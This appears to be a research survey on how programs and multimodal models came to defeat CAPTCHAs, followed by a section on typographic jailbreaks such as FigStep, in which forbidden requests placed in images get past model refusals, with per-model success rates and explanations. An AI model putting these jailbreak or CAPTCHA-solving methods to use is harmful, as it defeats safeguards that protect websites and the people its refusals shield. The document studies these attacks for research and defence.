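Chellapilla and Simard then tested whether the CAPTCHAs on real websites met the target. They labelled 2,500 pictures from each scheme by hand and split the work into the two steps of OCR, segmentation and recognition. For segmentation they wrote a short routine for each scheme. For recognition they trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns from examples to detect small patterns such as strokes and corners and to combine them into larger shapes. Their estimate of the total success rate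 is

success = segmentation rate × (recognition rate)ⁿ

where the recognition rate is the share of single characters the network reads correctly after correct segmentation.

| Scheme | Segmentation | Recognition per character | Average length | Whole string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
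| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.89% |

Even the two strongest schemes let the program through almost 500 times as often as the target allowed. A determined attacker could have reached higher success rates. Chellapilla and Simard did not use word lists, although EZ-Gimpy took its words from a short one, and they called their attack on Google's scheme "very simple".

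The segmentation routines were crude. Ticketmaster's text lay under a mesh of crossing lines, so the researchers thickened and then thinned everything, which erased the thin lines and left the heavy letters. For Google's scheme they looked for separate patches of ink, which usually failed because Google had pushed the letters together until they touched.

The formula implies that Google was protected mainly by the difficulty of finding the letters. If the program had found every letter but read them no better, its success rate would have risen from 4.9% to about 48%. If it had read every letter perfectly but found them no better, the rate would have risen only to 10.2%.

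Chellapilla and Simard concluded that most schemes were recognition tasks that machine learning could easily break, and that the harder schemes were strong because of segmentation. They also wrote that most errors came from segmentation, but this was true of only four of the six schemes. On Mailblocks, segmentation errors spoiled 11% of the pictures and misread letters spoiled another 23%. On Register.com, the figures were 5% and 48%. These exceptions don't undermine their conclusion about the strongest schemes, but recognition was not yet solved for every scheme with only a few thousand labelled letters to train on.

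They gave three reasons why segmentation is harder for a program. The program has to check for a letter at many places in the picture, which takes a lot of computing. It also has to reject everything that isn't a letter, and there are too many kinds of non-letter to learn them all from examples. Finally, it has to choose the right combination of candidates. If a picture has eight letters and the program finds twenty candidates, there are 125,970 ways to pick eight.

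### People against a network on single letters

If programs could learn to recognise distorted letters, a website might distort them more. In 2005 Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, tested whether people would still read the distorted characters better than programs. They used capital letters and digits in Times New Roman, leaving out I, O, Q, 0 and 1 because they are easy to confuse. For each experiment they generated 110,000 distorted characters, trained a network on 90,000 of them and tested it on 10,000 it hadn't seen. Neither the network nor the human readers had to find the characters before identifying them. The readers were 44 employees of a large software company, who saw ten characters at a time, each in its own box, and took an average of 19 seconds per screen.

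In each of seven experiments, the researchers increased one kind of distortion until it was far worse than any website would use. In five of them, they added arcs (short curved lines) and varied their density.

| Distortion | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Small ripples along the strokes | Accurate up to level 40, poor from level 60 | Above 99.5% up to level 60, above 96% at level 80 |
| Bending and stretching the whole letter | Above 85% at every level | Slightly better than people |
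| Thin arcs across the letter | Accurate up to density 1.5, then much worse | Above 95% at every density |
| Thick arcs across the letter | Rapidly worse above density 0.5 | Also worse, but well ahead of people |
| Thick arcs beside the letter | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Thin arcs in the background colour | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Thick arcs in the background colour | Slightly worse above density 1.5 | Almost unchanged |

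The network matched or beat people in all seven experiments, and its lead was usually widest when the letters were heavily distorted. Distorting them further would therefore have kept people out before it stopped programs.

The network made the most errors on letters crossed by thick arcs. In the companion paper on segmentation, Chellapilla and colleagues report that it misread 34% of characters at the highest density, 13 arcs per single-letter image. Even at that error rate, by the formula, it would read about 3.6% of eight-character strings correctly, provided it knew where the letters were.

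The comparison favours the network because the researchers trained it on tens of thousands of letters with exactly the distortion used in the test, while the people had no practice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that programs of 2005 generally read better than people. CAPTCHA designers still have to worry about trained programs, because an attacker can collect and label as many pictures from a website as he needs.

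### Hiding the letters among false ones

The segmentation paper also reported how well people read eight-character strings. They read at least 92% of the characters correctly with up to 36 thick arcs in the picture, as long as the arcs didn't cross the letters. A program searching for letters, however, might mistake each arc for part of one.

Chellapilla and colleagues built their new design on this difference. They scattered arcs among the letters as false candidates and, in a harder version, packed the picture with them. Microsoft already used a similar design for Hotmail. An earlier Microsoft paper, *Using Character Recognition and Segmentation to Tell Computer from Humans*, reports that a test with hard segmentation had significantly cut daily registrations with little effect on customer support. Some people may have given up without complaining, but if the test had stopped many real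 customers from registering, support calls would probably have increased.

In the user test, 38 employees read ten pictures of each version. They got over 91% of the characters right in the first version and over 89% in the harder one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These figures are for single characters, while the 90% target is for passing the whole test, and the paper doesn't give the pass rates. If errors were independent, people would get all eight characters right only 47% of the time at 91% accuracy per character, and 39% of the time at 89%. Errors probably weren't independent, since some pictures are harder than others and some people are more careless, so the true pass rates may have been higher.

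The evidence that programs would fail was even weaker. Chellapilla and colleagues argued that their earlier segmentation routines would not work on the new design, and they outlined a better attack without building it. The attacker would run a trained network across the whole picture, collect everything that looked like a letter, and choose the most probable sequence of eight from left to right. If the network found eight false candidates along with the eight real letters, there would be 12,870 ways to choose eight, and with 24 false candidates there would be over 10 million. A program doesn't have to guess blindly, because it can rule out overlapping letters and prefer the candidates the network scores highest.

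All the sample pictures also had exactly eight characters, which helps an attacker. Bursztein and colleagues later showed that, on eBay's and Baidu's CAPTCHAs, a program given the string's length can make a good guess at where to cut it, even when it can't find the gaps between the letters.

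## How machines learned to solve CAPTCHAs

By 2005 Microsoft's researchers had concluded that programs could identify a distorted letter once it was located, so a secure CAPTCHA had to make its letters hard to locate. Other researchers took about eight years to get around that defence. Websites then moved from letters to pictures, and later to checks on how visitors behave.

### Solvers built for one test

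Ordinary OCR failed on EZ-Gimpy, Yahoo's early CAPTCHA, because the letters were bent and the background was textured. Mori and Malik's 2003 solver, described in *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, used methods they had developed for recognising everyday objects. It looked for letter shapes in the clutter and linked them into a word, much as a related program of theirs linked hands, feet and faces into a person. A stray line that looked like a "T" did little harm, because the shapes around it rarely completed a word. The solver read 92% of 191 test images correctly, taking a few seconds on each.

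A harder version, Gimpy, showed ten words overlaid in pairs and asked the visitor to name three of them. The solver passed 33% of the time, about what Mori and Malik would expect from a program that got single words right 70% of the time. Some of these pictures were hard even for people.

Yan and El Ahmad, in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008), list several other early successes. Moy and colleagues raised the success rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99% by estimating how each picture had been distorted. Yan and El Ahmad had solved several tests almost 100% of the time by counting the pixels in each letter, although the best OCR programs could not read them. This works when a distortion moves a letter's pixels around without much changing their number, so that a bent "W" still has far more pixels than a bent "I".

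In 2008, Yan and El Ahmad attacked Microsoft's Hotmail test, which hid eight capital letters or digits among decoy arcs. Thick arcs lay beside the characters, thin ones crossed them, and others in the background colour cut cracks through them. Yan and El Ahmad studied 100 of these pictures and wrote a program that filled the narrowest cracks, cut the picture wherever a column of pixels had no ink, and treated each connected patch as an object. The program then had to tell arcs from characters. Thick arcs usually had few pixels and lay near the edge, and they never enclosed a hole, as an "A", a "B" or an "8" does. Microsoft had kept the thick arcs from touching the characters so that people could read them, but this also made it easier for the program to remove the arcs whole.

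On 500 new pictures, the program separated all eight characters in the right order more than 90% of the time, taking about 80 milliseconds per picture. Yan and El Ahmad estimated that a solver built on it would pass more than 60% of the time, while Microsoft had set a limit of 0.01%. Existing recognition was good enough for this, since the solver would need to read only 95% of single characters correctly.

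Microsoft learned of the weakness only because the researchers reported it in September 2007. They kept it confidential until April 2008 at the company's request.

### Finding and reading letters in one step

Each of these solvers relied on the quirks of one test or a few similar ones, so a website could stop it by changing the image. By 2013 most large sites pushed letters together until they overlapped, a defence that had withstood years of attempts. In 2014 *The End is Nigh*, by Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, presented a solver that used the same method on every site.

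Earlier solvers cut the picture into letters before reading it, so if two touching shapes could be either "cl" or "d", they had to choose before trying to read either. The new solver tried many possible cuts, scored how closely each piece resembled a known letter, and picked the sequence of letters with the best overall score. Early versions took up to nine hours on a 12-letter picture. Dropping unlikely cuts reduced the average time on one of Baidu's CAPTCHAs from 246 seconds to 3.9, but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

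| Test | Solver of 2014 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu (2011) | 38.7% | 5% |
| Baidu (2013) | 55.2% | 51% |
| CNN | 51.1% | 16% |
| eBay | 51.4% | 43% |
| reCAPTCHA (2011) | 22.7% | 40.4% |
| reCAPTCHA (2013) | 22.3% | not given |
| Wikipedia | 28.3% | 25% |
| Yahoo | 5.3% | not given |

The researchers trained the solver on fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures from each site, tested it on about 1,000 others, and never adjusted its settings. Its success rates were all above 1%, the threshold at which Bursztein's earlier study counted a CAPTCHA as broken. The paper's abstract gives 33.34% for reCAPTCHA, which doesn't match the detailed results. An older solver written specifically for reCAPTCHA did better on the 2011 version of that test, but its developers acknowledged that it could not read CNN's CAPTCHA.

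Redesigning the pictures didn't help the websites much. Baidu switched to hollow letters between 2011 and 2013, and the solver's success rate rose from 39% to 55%. Google distorted its text more aggressively, and the success rate there barely changed.

Google's own researchers had by then obtained a far better result. In December 2013 Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a neural network for reading house numbers in photographs. It did not cut the picture up at all. It looked at the whole image and estimated how many characters there were and what stood in each position:

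P(text) = P(length is n) × P(1st character) × … × P(nth character)

The paper illustrates this with the house number 175, next to a door edge that could be mistaken for a "1". With idealised values, the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a length of three and 0.9 to each digit, and multiplying these gives 0.66 for "175". For "1751", it gives 0.09 to a length of four, 0.9 to each of the first three digits and 0.2 to the final "1", for a product of 0.013. The network reads the number as 175 without locating the boundaries between digits.

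The researchers trained a similar network on millions of pictures from reCAPTCHA's hardest category. It read 99.8% of 100,000 single-word test pictures correctly, far above the 22% in the table, although the two groups used different pictures. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. Google could easily get millions of labelled pictures of its own test, while an outsider would have to pay for them. At one cent per label, a million would cost $10,000, which a large spam operation could afford.

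Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the result did not make reCAPTCHA as a whole less effective, because the service already weighed other signs that a visitor was human. They worked for the company that ran reCAPTCHA, so they had an interest in making that claim. But they conceded that distorted text alone was now much less useful as a test.

### What stronger distortion cost people

Bursztein's group measured how far letters would have to overlap to stop their 2014 solver. They paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to read 16,000 pictures of six letters each, with 2,000 pictures at each of eight spacings, from no gap between the letters to an overlap of seven pixels. They tested the solver on pictures with the same spacings. Overlapping the letters enough to push its success rate close to zero would have left people reading fewer than 20% of the pictures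 correctly.

They threw out answers that took less than 4 seconds or more than 15, reasoning that these were probably not honest attempts. This may overstate how well people did, since someone struggling with a hard picture could easily need more than 15 seconds.

Longer strings cost people time as well as accuracy. For random strings, the researchers found that people's solving time followed a straight line:

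seconds = 2.6 + 0.97 × number of characters

A person takes about 8 seconds to solve a six-character CAPTCHA and about 10 seconds to solve an eight-character one. If that trend continued, the 88-character string needed to limit a fairly accurate program to the Microsoft target would take a person almost a minute and a half. The solver averaged 6.2 seconds on real CAPTCHAs of various lengths.

A website has a serious problem if its CAPTCHA turns away one customer in five, but spammers needed only a few recipients to read their distorted advertisements.

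### Paying people to solve them

An attacker's program can get past a CAPTCHA without reading it, by sending the picture to a paid worker and entering whatever the worker types. Bursztein's group argued that publishing their solver would do little harm, partly because reproducing it would be more complex and expensive than hiring cheap labour.

By their timing formula, a worker could solve about 350 eight-character CAPTCHAs an hour. At the one cent each that Microsoft's researchers had assumed, the worker would earn about $3.50 an hour, so the price could fall further wherever people would work for less.

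A website often can't tell whether people or software are solving its CAPTCHAs. In February 2008 a security firm analysed a program that was opening Windows Live accounts to send spam. The program sent each CAPTCHA image to a remote server, and about 30–35% of its attempts succeeded. Yan and El Ahmad thought it unclear whether the answers came from people or software. The low success rate doesn't show that software was responsible, because careless workers could also do this badly on strings of eight distorted characters.

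Paid workers can also solve any puzzle that websites put in place of distorted text, because a CAPTCHA has to be easy for people.

### Pictures, behaviour and proof of work

Many later tests asked visitors to recognise things instead of letters. An early example, Asirra, showed photographs of cats and dogs. Researchers broke it within a year with a program that learned to tell the animals apart by texture. Bursztein's group also mention a test with moving letters in a video, which two teams broke, and one that asked visitors to straighten a distorted picture, which was broken with 23 lines of code.

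Google's reCAPTCHA became by far the most widely used CAPTCHA. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) explain how its second version works. The visitor ticks a box labelled "I'm not a robot", and Google's software assesses the browser, its cookies and its browsing history. Visitors with a good reputation pass at once. Others have to select, for example, every photograph that shows a fire hydrant from a set of nine, or every square that shows part of a motorcycle in a photograph divided into sixteen squares.

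In 2016 a program by Sivakorn and colleagues solved 70.8% of reCAPTCHA's picture challenges, taking 19 seconds each. In 2024 Plesner and colleagues reported near-perfect results after training one of their models on about 14,000 labelled images, though that model recognised only the 13 kinds of object it had learned. In 2025 a solver by Teoh and colleagues, built on a commercial multimodal model, was not limited to a fixed set of objects. It solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 kinds of CAPTCHA at 2.4 cents each, more than the one cent Microsoft's researchers had assumed for a human worker.

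In 2026, Sivakorn and Gottlieb passed 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions (92.6%) using only free models that ran on an ordinary laptop, with no training on CAPTCHAs. The median successful session took 57 seconds. They used browsers with no history and no Google account so that reCAPTCHA would always show pictures. They reported the findings to Google that September.

The models weren't especially accurate. On a collection of saved challenges, they chose exactly the right pictures 58% of the time with nine photographs and 43.5% of the time with sixteen squares. They passed so many sessions partly because the site offers another challenge after a wrong answer. If one success in five attempts were enough and the attempts were independent, even the lower figure would give

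1 − (1 − 0.435)⁵ ≈ 94%

Sivakorn and Gottlieb also think the site accepts some imperfect answers because people disagree about, for example, whether the rider counts as part of a motorcycle. Both kinds of leniency are meant to help human visitors, but they help programs just as much.

The third version of reCAPTCHA shows no puzzle to most visitors. It monitors how they use the site and scores each from 0.0 (very suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely human), and the site's owner sets the passing score. A visitor who scores too low may get a picture challenge. Sivakorn and Gottlieb regard this as the weak point, because a program that fails the behaviour check gets a second chance at a puzzle it can solve.

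In 2014, Bursztein's group suggested judging visitors by reputation, but thought that only large providers had enough users and knew enough about the network to do it. This method also shifts the burden to people without a record. Someone who regularly deletes cookies or has just bought a computer looks much like a program in a fresh browser, and will probably see more puzzles.

Proof of work, another alternative, gives the visitor's browser a calculation rather than testing whether the visitor is human. The browser can solve it only by trial and error, but the website can check the answer in one step. For example, the browser may have to find a number that, when scrambled with the site's own number by a fixed formula, gives a result starting with 20 binary zeros. This takes about a million tries (2²⁰) on average, or about one second for a computer that makes a million tries a second.

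Requiring a second of computing for each new account barely delays someone opening just one. A spammer who wants a million accounts needs about 12 days on a single computer, but a network like SpamThru, with its 73,000 infected machines, could do the work in about 14 seconds. Better AI does not weaken this defence, but the computing delays every visitor, and people with slow phones wait longest.

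### How multimodal models do on the newer tests

Distorted text is no longer much of a test for multimodal models. Luo, Li and colleagues left it out of their benchmark, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), because even simple models could solve it. In June 2026, Song, Su and colleagues reported in *HLL* that four of the eight models they tested (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) transcribed 100% of the distorted codes. The weakest model transcribed 42%.

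Puzzles that require a series of actions are harder for machines. Researchers use them to test computer-using agents, in which a multimodal model looks at screenshots and responds with clicks, drags and keystrokes. Luo and colleagues tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as adding up dice, sliding a piece into a gap or clicking icons in a given order. In May 2025, people solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40%.

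In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 new test puzzles of the same 20 types. In September 2026 they reported success rates of 94.1% for people, from a sample of only two, and between 49.4% and 69.2% for three commercial models. A small open model that they trained on these types reached 71.7%. The gap between people and the best system thus shrank from 53 percentage points to 22 in 16 months, though the comparison is rough because the puzzles were new and the small model had been trained on their types.

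Before training, the small model had solved only 11.4% of the puzzles, mostly because it usually failed to submit an answer when it had to press a button, rather than because it couldn't see the puzzle. It averaged 56.6% on the four types of puzzle that submit themselves, but never got above 0.5% on the 16 that require pressing a button at the end. Training removed most of this problem. With five attempts at each puzzle, the trained model solved 86%. That was before a final round of training, which added about one point to its score on a single attempt.

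Four of the 20 CAPTCHA types accounted for three-fifths of the remaining performance gap between the trained model and people. In *CaptchaAgent*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the agents they tested still had much of their difficulty with exact counting, judging positions precisely and carrying out steps in the right order.

Some researchers want to build new tests on these weaknesses. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports that advanced agents solved existing tests effectively, and proposes puzzles that depend on handling objects on the screen. In one of its examples, an agent looked over a jigsaw and pressed the submit button without dragging any pieces. But Zhang and colleagues had fixed a comparable failure with some extra training. Tests like these work only until programs learn the missing skill, and anyone with enough sample puzzles can train them.

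Making existing puzzles harder still works to some extent. In the HLL benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 98% of puzzles across five types at the normal setting and 62% at the hard setting. The hard setting gives some puzzles a smaller slider handle and less room for error, which would also shut out some people with poor eyesight or unsteady hands.

The scores fell much further when Song and colleagues also checked how the agent reached its answers, which they did for eight types of puzzle. Their software rejected a correct answer if, for example, the puzzle piece jumped into place without crossing the space in between, or if every click landed at the same distance and angle from the centre of its target.

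| Model | Eight types, answer only | Same types, answer and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 5.0% |

These checks ran in a simulation and were simpler than those of a commercial service. They also tested something different from the puzzles, since an agent can read the picture perfectly and still fail them. A website that used them would need to know how often they reject real people, such as those who move the pointer with a keyboard or an assistive device.

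The advantage from checking behaviour may not last either. In October 2026, Song, Peng and colleagues tested newer models on nine types of puzzle that check behaviour (*Correct Answers, Closed Gates*). With the same standard software for controlling the screen, GPT-5.4 passed 11.1% and GPT-5.5 passed 66.7%, while Claude Opus rose from 38.9% in version 4.6 to 61.1% in version 4.8. With the researchers' own control software, GPT-5.5 passed 80%.

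But the agents were slow. With the standard software, GPT-5.5 took an average of 167 seconds per puzzle and Claude Opus 4.8 took 209, counting failed attempts. Sivakorn and Gottlieb report that a reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes without an answer, so on a live site agents this slow could run out of time even when they had the right answer.

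## Why text in an image can get past a multimodal model's refusals

The ability to read text in images lets multimodal models solve CAPTCHAs, but it also makes typographic jailbreaks possible. In 2023, putting a forbidden request in an image and pairing it with a harmless typed prompt worked most of the time on openly available models. The simplest version of this attack almost always fails on several models from 2025 and 2026, though more elaborate image attacks still succeed.

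### Text that changed a label

Researchers had shown that text in a picture could mislead an AI model before anyone used it to get past refusals. Early in 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a vision system trained on images and text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a single unit in CLIP that responded to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another unit responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and according to OpenAI's summary of the work, triggering it could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP took for an iPod because of a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on it.

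This attack needed only pen and paper. The note gave CLIP false evidence about the apple, and CLIP mislabeled it, but no rule prevented the correct label. In a typographic jailbreak, the attacker wants a correct answer that the model is supposed to withhold, and the text isn't false evidence.

Both attacks depend on a model that has learned to read text in images. CLIP also connects them directly, because LLaVA, one of the first models researchers demonstrated the jailbreak on, uses a version of CLIP as its image encoder.

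### The FigStep experiment

To test their jailbreak, FigStep, Gong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 questions on each of ten topics that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies restricted, and checked all 500 questions by hand. The topics included illegal activity, hate speech and malware, and three concerned expert advice. The researchers put the questions to six open models, first as typed text and then using FigStep. They judged the answers themselves, and counted FigStep as successful on a question if any of five attempts produced a forbidden answer.

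| Model | Language model inside it | Typed question | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, smaller | Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, larger | Vicuna 1.5, 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna, 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna, 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | | 44.8% | 82.5% |

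The Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 shows the effect most clearly, because Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat extensively to refuse. On the seven topics other than expert advice, it gave forbidden answers to 5% of the typed questions and 77% of the FigStep ones. The version built on Vicuna 13B rarely refused even typed questions, so the attack could hardly raise its rate of forbidden answers.

CogVLM's jump from 8.2% with typed questions to 87% with FigStep is misleading. The model handled text without a picture poorly and often replied that the image didn't contain the information, which counts as safe but isn't a refusal. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% for typed questions and 81.6% for FigStep, so the attack's advantage shrinks from 38 percentage points to 29.

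Allowing five attempts also raised the success rate, though not by as much as one might expect. With a single attempt the rate was 82% on LLaVA and about 60% on MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM. If attempts were independent, a 60% chance per attempt would give

1 − (1 − 0.6)⁵ ≈ 99%

over five. The rates in that smaller test were 90% and 82%, which suggests that the models refused some questions consistently.

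The researchers also compared FigStep with five known text-only jailbreaks on 150 questions that the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 never answered when they were typed. FigStep succeeded on 82% of the questions about illegal activity, 38% of those about hate speech and 86% of those about malware. The best text-only method reached 52%, 22% and 54% on the same topics.

### Picture or wording?

FigStep moved the forbidden words into a picture and replaced the question with unfinished content for the model to complete. Either change might explain why the attack got past refusals. A model might fail to recognise a forbidden request in a picture, or it might handle the task as filling in missing text, without triggering a refusal.

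To separate these explanations, Gong and colleagues varied the picture and the wording independently, using 50 of their questions and three of their models.

| Version of the request | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Plain question in a picture | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Content to complete, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Content to complete, in a picture (FigStep) | 92% | 90% | 82% |

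Neither the picture nor the wording was enough by itself. With the picture alone, the second row is lower than the first for LLaVA, and the difference for MiniGPT-4 is only four questions out of 50, which could be chance. The completion wording did help when typed (third row), especially on LLaVA, but much less than the full attack (fourth row).

The two changes also did more together than their separate effects would predict. If the effects simply added up, the expected rate would be

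plain question in a picture + typed completion − typed question

which gives 0 + 60 − 32 = 28% for LLaVA and 26 + 30 − 18 = 38% for MiniGPT-4. The actual rates were 92% and 90%. CogVLM's figures fit the same pattern, but they say less because it handled typed requests so badly.

The attack also relied on the typed request. When the researchers sent the FigStep picture alone, LLaVA gave a forbidden answer 4% of the time, MiniGPT-4 did so 34% of the time, and CogVLM never did. Without an instruction, the models often failed to work out what the user wanted.

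### Results on models of 2025 and 2026

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) repeated the FigStep attack on five newer models with 313 forbidden requests. They also tried four other image attacks, most of which disguise the request or surround it with misleading context.

| Model | FigStep | Best of the four other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 83% |
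| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29% | 96% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 73% | 84% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with those of 2023, because Chen and colleagues made one attempt per request and had a language model judge the answers. A 13% chance per attempt would become about 50% over five independent attempts, and a second judge gave results that differed by up to 18 points. Neither problem affects the near-zero results much. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly resisted FigStep, but developers had had years to prepare for that published attack. GPT-4o's 83% also shows that its resistance didn't extend to every other image attack.

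Chen and colleagues also tested whether the content of the picture mattered. GPT-4o answered 1.3% of the requests as text alone, none with an unrelated harmless picture attached, and 28.4% with one of the attack pictures.

Two other groups compared the same words typed and shown in an image, and both found that requests in images usually succeeded no more often. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, combined 272 forbidden requests with six kinds of wording and five kinds of accompanying picture, then gave each combination to 16 models twice, once with the request typed and once with it in an image. Typed requests succeeded 50.7% of the time and those in images 40.6%. Misreading explains little of the difference, because the rates were 50.9% and 42.3% when the researchers excluded cases in which the model misunderstood the request.

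The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave forbidden answers 9% of the time overall, and moving the words into a picture changed its rate by less than one point. Gemini 3 Flash's rate differed by 34 points between the two forms. GPT-5 had the lowest overall rate, 2.2%, but it was also the judge, so the figure would be more convincing if an independent judge confirmed it. On most models, wording had a larger effect than the picture. Across the 16 models, the most successful of the six kinds of wording beat the least successful by more than 40 points.

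*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found a similar result with 1,000 prompts. The typed versions succeeded 36% of the time on GPT-4o and 47% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the most successful image versions succeeded 8% and 22% of the time. On Qwen3-VL the two forms did about equally well. The prompts favoured typed text because they came from a collection of jailbreaks that people or programs had designed to work as text. About a quarter were strings that a program had optimised character by character, and their success rate on GPT-4o fell from 76% when typed to 5% in images. But the jailbreaks written in ordinary language also did worse in images, falling from 10% to 2% on GPT-4o and from 43% to 21% on Claude.

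All of these figures come from outside researchers, not from the system cards in which developers describe their own safety tests. Outside tests can show that a newer model refuses more often, but not what its developer changed.

### The model has to read the text

A model can't act on a request it can't read. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this by showing each of their prompts at twelve text sizes.

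| Model | Smallest text | Best size | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 7.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 21.6% | 46.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15.0% | 75.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9% | 48.2% | 48.9% |

Success rose steeply over the first few text sizes and then levelled off, which would make sense if the attack needs legible text but doesn't benefit from making it any larger. Even at the smallest size, Qwen3-VL complied with almost a quarter of the prompts. It may have read some of them, or the judge may have counted some failed attacks as successes.

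*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested whether text in an image could make a model produce a word chosen by an attacker. On the largest version of LLaVA 1.6, the success rate rose from 2% with the smallest text to 69% with the largest, and from 25% with faint text to 69% with solid text. On the three smaller versions, it was zero at every size and opacity. Those versions may have been unable to read the text, or may have read and ignored it.

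In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) found that legibility has a more complicated effect. They gave ten models images of 770 forbidden requests at different levels of quality, and measured how accurately each model transcribed the text and how often it complied. At the lowest quality, the models could neither read the requests nor answer them. At high quality, they read almost everything and refused about as often as they did with typed text. At intermediate quality, they could still read most of the text but refused less often.

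| Model | Typed | Hard-to-read picture | Characters read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 42.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.3% | 69.7% | 96.7% |

The rates for pictures are each model's highest across the quality levels, which biases the comparison slightly in their favour. With 770 requests, picking the best of a dozen results should add only a few percentage points by chance, far less than the gap for Claude.

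Song and colleagues found that blur raised the attack success rate from 8% to 65% on a Qwen3-VL model. This partly conflicts with Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that moderate blur changed little and heavy blur made attacks fail more often. Both results could be right if refusals weaken only within a narrow range of image quality that Balakrishnan's two levels of blur missed. The two studies also used different prompts, and nobody seems to have tested both sets under the same conditions.

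### Did safety training carry over to images?

The most common explanation for the jailbreak is that developers taught models to refuse mainly with typed examples. MiniGPT-4 fits this explanation well because it uses Llama 2 Chat unchanged, and Llama 2 Chat had learned to refuse before it received any pictures. If that training didn't cover pictures, one would expect the fall in refusals that Gong and colleagues measured.

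In newer models, refusal training seems to carry over in part to text in images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open models with 472 harmful requests. The models refused 79% to almost 100% of the requests when they were typed. When the typed prompt was a neutral request for instructions and the harmful part was in a picture, the models refused 10% to 93% of requests if the picture showed that part as a scene, and 62% to 100% if it showed it as written text. Eight of the ten refused written text in a picture less often than typed text, though only three by more than ten percentage points.

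Li and colleagues then looked for the units inside each model that produced refusals. They replaced a unit's activity with its average level during safe requests and checked whether the model refused less often. For typed requests, they found 88 such units per model on average, fewer than one in 10,000. Suppressing them cut refusals by 9 to 33 points on requests like those used to find them. For harmful pictures, they found between zero and nine, and suppressing these made no consistent difference.

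They concluded that text in a picture triggers the refusal mechanism the model learned from typed text, whereas a harmful scene mostly doesn't. This would explain why, on many models, clear pictures of text now get past refusals no more often than typed text. It doesn't explain why some models still refuse pictures of text less often, since a request can trigger the mechanism too weakly to cause a refusal.

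### How the model represents a pictured request

A second explanation is that the model may compute different embeddings and other internal values for the same words when they arrive as a picture. Its refusals may depend on values typical of typed text.

In 2023, Gong and colleagues plotted the internal representations of forbidden questions and similar harmless ones. On LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two groups formed separate clusters when the questions were typed, but overlapped when they were presented as text in an image, in FigStep's form. On CogVLM, the groups overlapped in every form. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they can suggest why the images get past refusals but can't establish it.

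*MMAligner* (2026) used typed requests to find the boundary between representations that lead to refusal and those that don't. Most unsafe typed requests fell on the refusal side, while unsafe requests that included images tended to fall on the other side, even though the boundary still separated refusals from non-refusals.

Song and colleagues trained simple classifiers on typed text to detect harmful content at each layer, or processing stage, of a model. The classifiers detected harm in the early layers for typed text and clear pictures of text, but only in later layers for hard-to-read pictures. The researchers suggest that the model is still deciphering the text in the layers that would normally trigger a refusal. They call this "cognitive overload", but they measured only a delay and did not show that the model runs out of some limited resource.

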